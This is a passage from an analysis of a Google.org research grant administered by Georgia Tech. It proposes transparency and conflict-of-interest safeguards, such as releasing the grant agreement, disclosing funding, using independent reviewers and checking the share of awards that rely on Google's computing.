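The grant agreement would answer most questions about Google's power. It should show whether Google.org can help choose projects, see results early, delay publication or claim rights to the software. It should also show whether anyone must use Google's cloud and what the computing will cost after the third year. Georgia Tech is a public university, so people could request the agreement under Georgia's open records law, although parts might be exempt.

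Open licences would let other institutions adapt the tools to different machines, but they would still have to pay for that work, so a working version on a public computer matters too. Georgia Tech could publish the speed of each tool on Nexus and on Google's chips, so users would know if one version had fallen behind.

Papers from the 15 funded projects should name Google.org as well as Georgia Tech, which will award the grants. Otherwise readers might never learn that the money came from Google. Bosten and Kleinberg recommend that authors include a simple conflict-of-interest statement when they submit a paper. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure isn't enough and favour cutting or severely limiting financial ties. Disclosure is probably enough for research on soil or proteins, but a study that compares Google's products with a competitor's would be safer with money from another source.

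Reviewers with no recent ties to Google should choose the projects, using criteria that Georgia Tech publishes in advance. Such reviewers shouldn't be too hard to find. Even in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample of social media researchers, only 8% of authors had detectable ties to Google, though the true share may be higher and AI specialists may have more ties.

Georgia Tech could also report how many applicants and how many winners planned to use Google's computers. With only 15 awards, a small difference between the two proportions could easily be chance. If 30% of a large group of equally good applicants planned to use Google's computers, a random draw would produce seven or more such winners about 13% of the time. Twelve or more would be very unlikely by chance, and Georgia Tech would need to explain why those projects were better.
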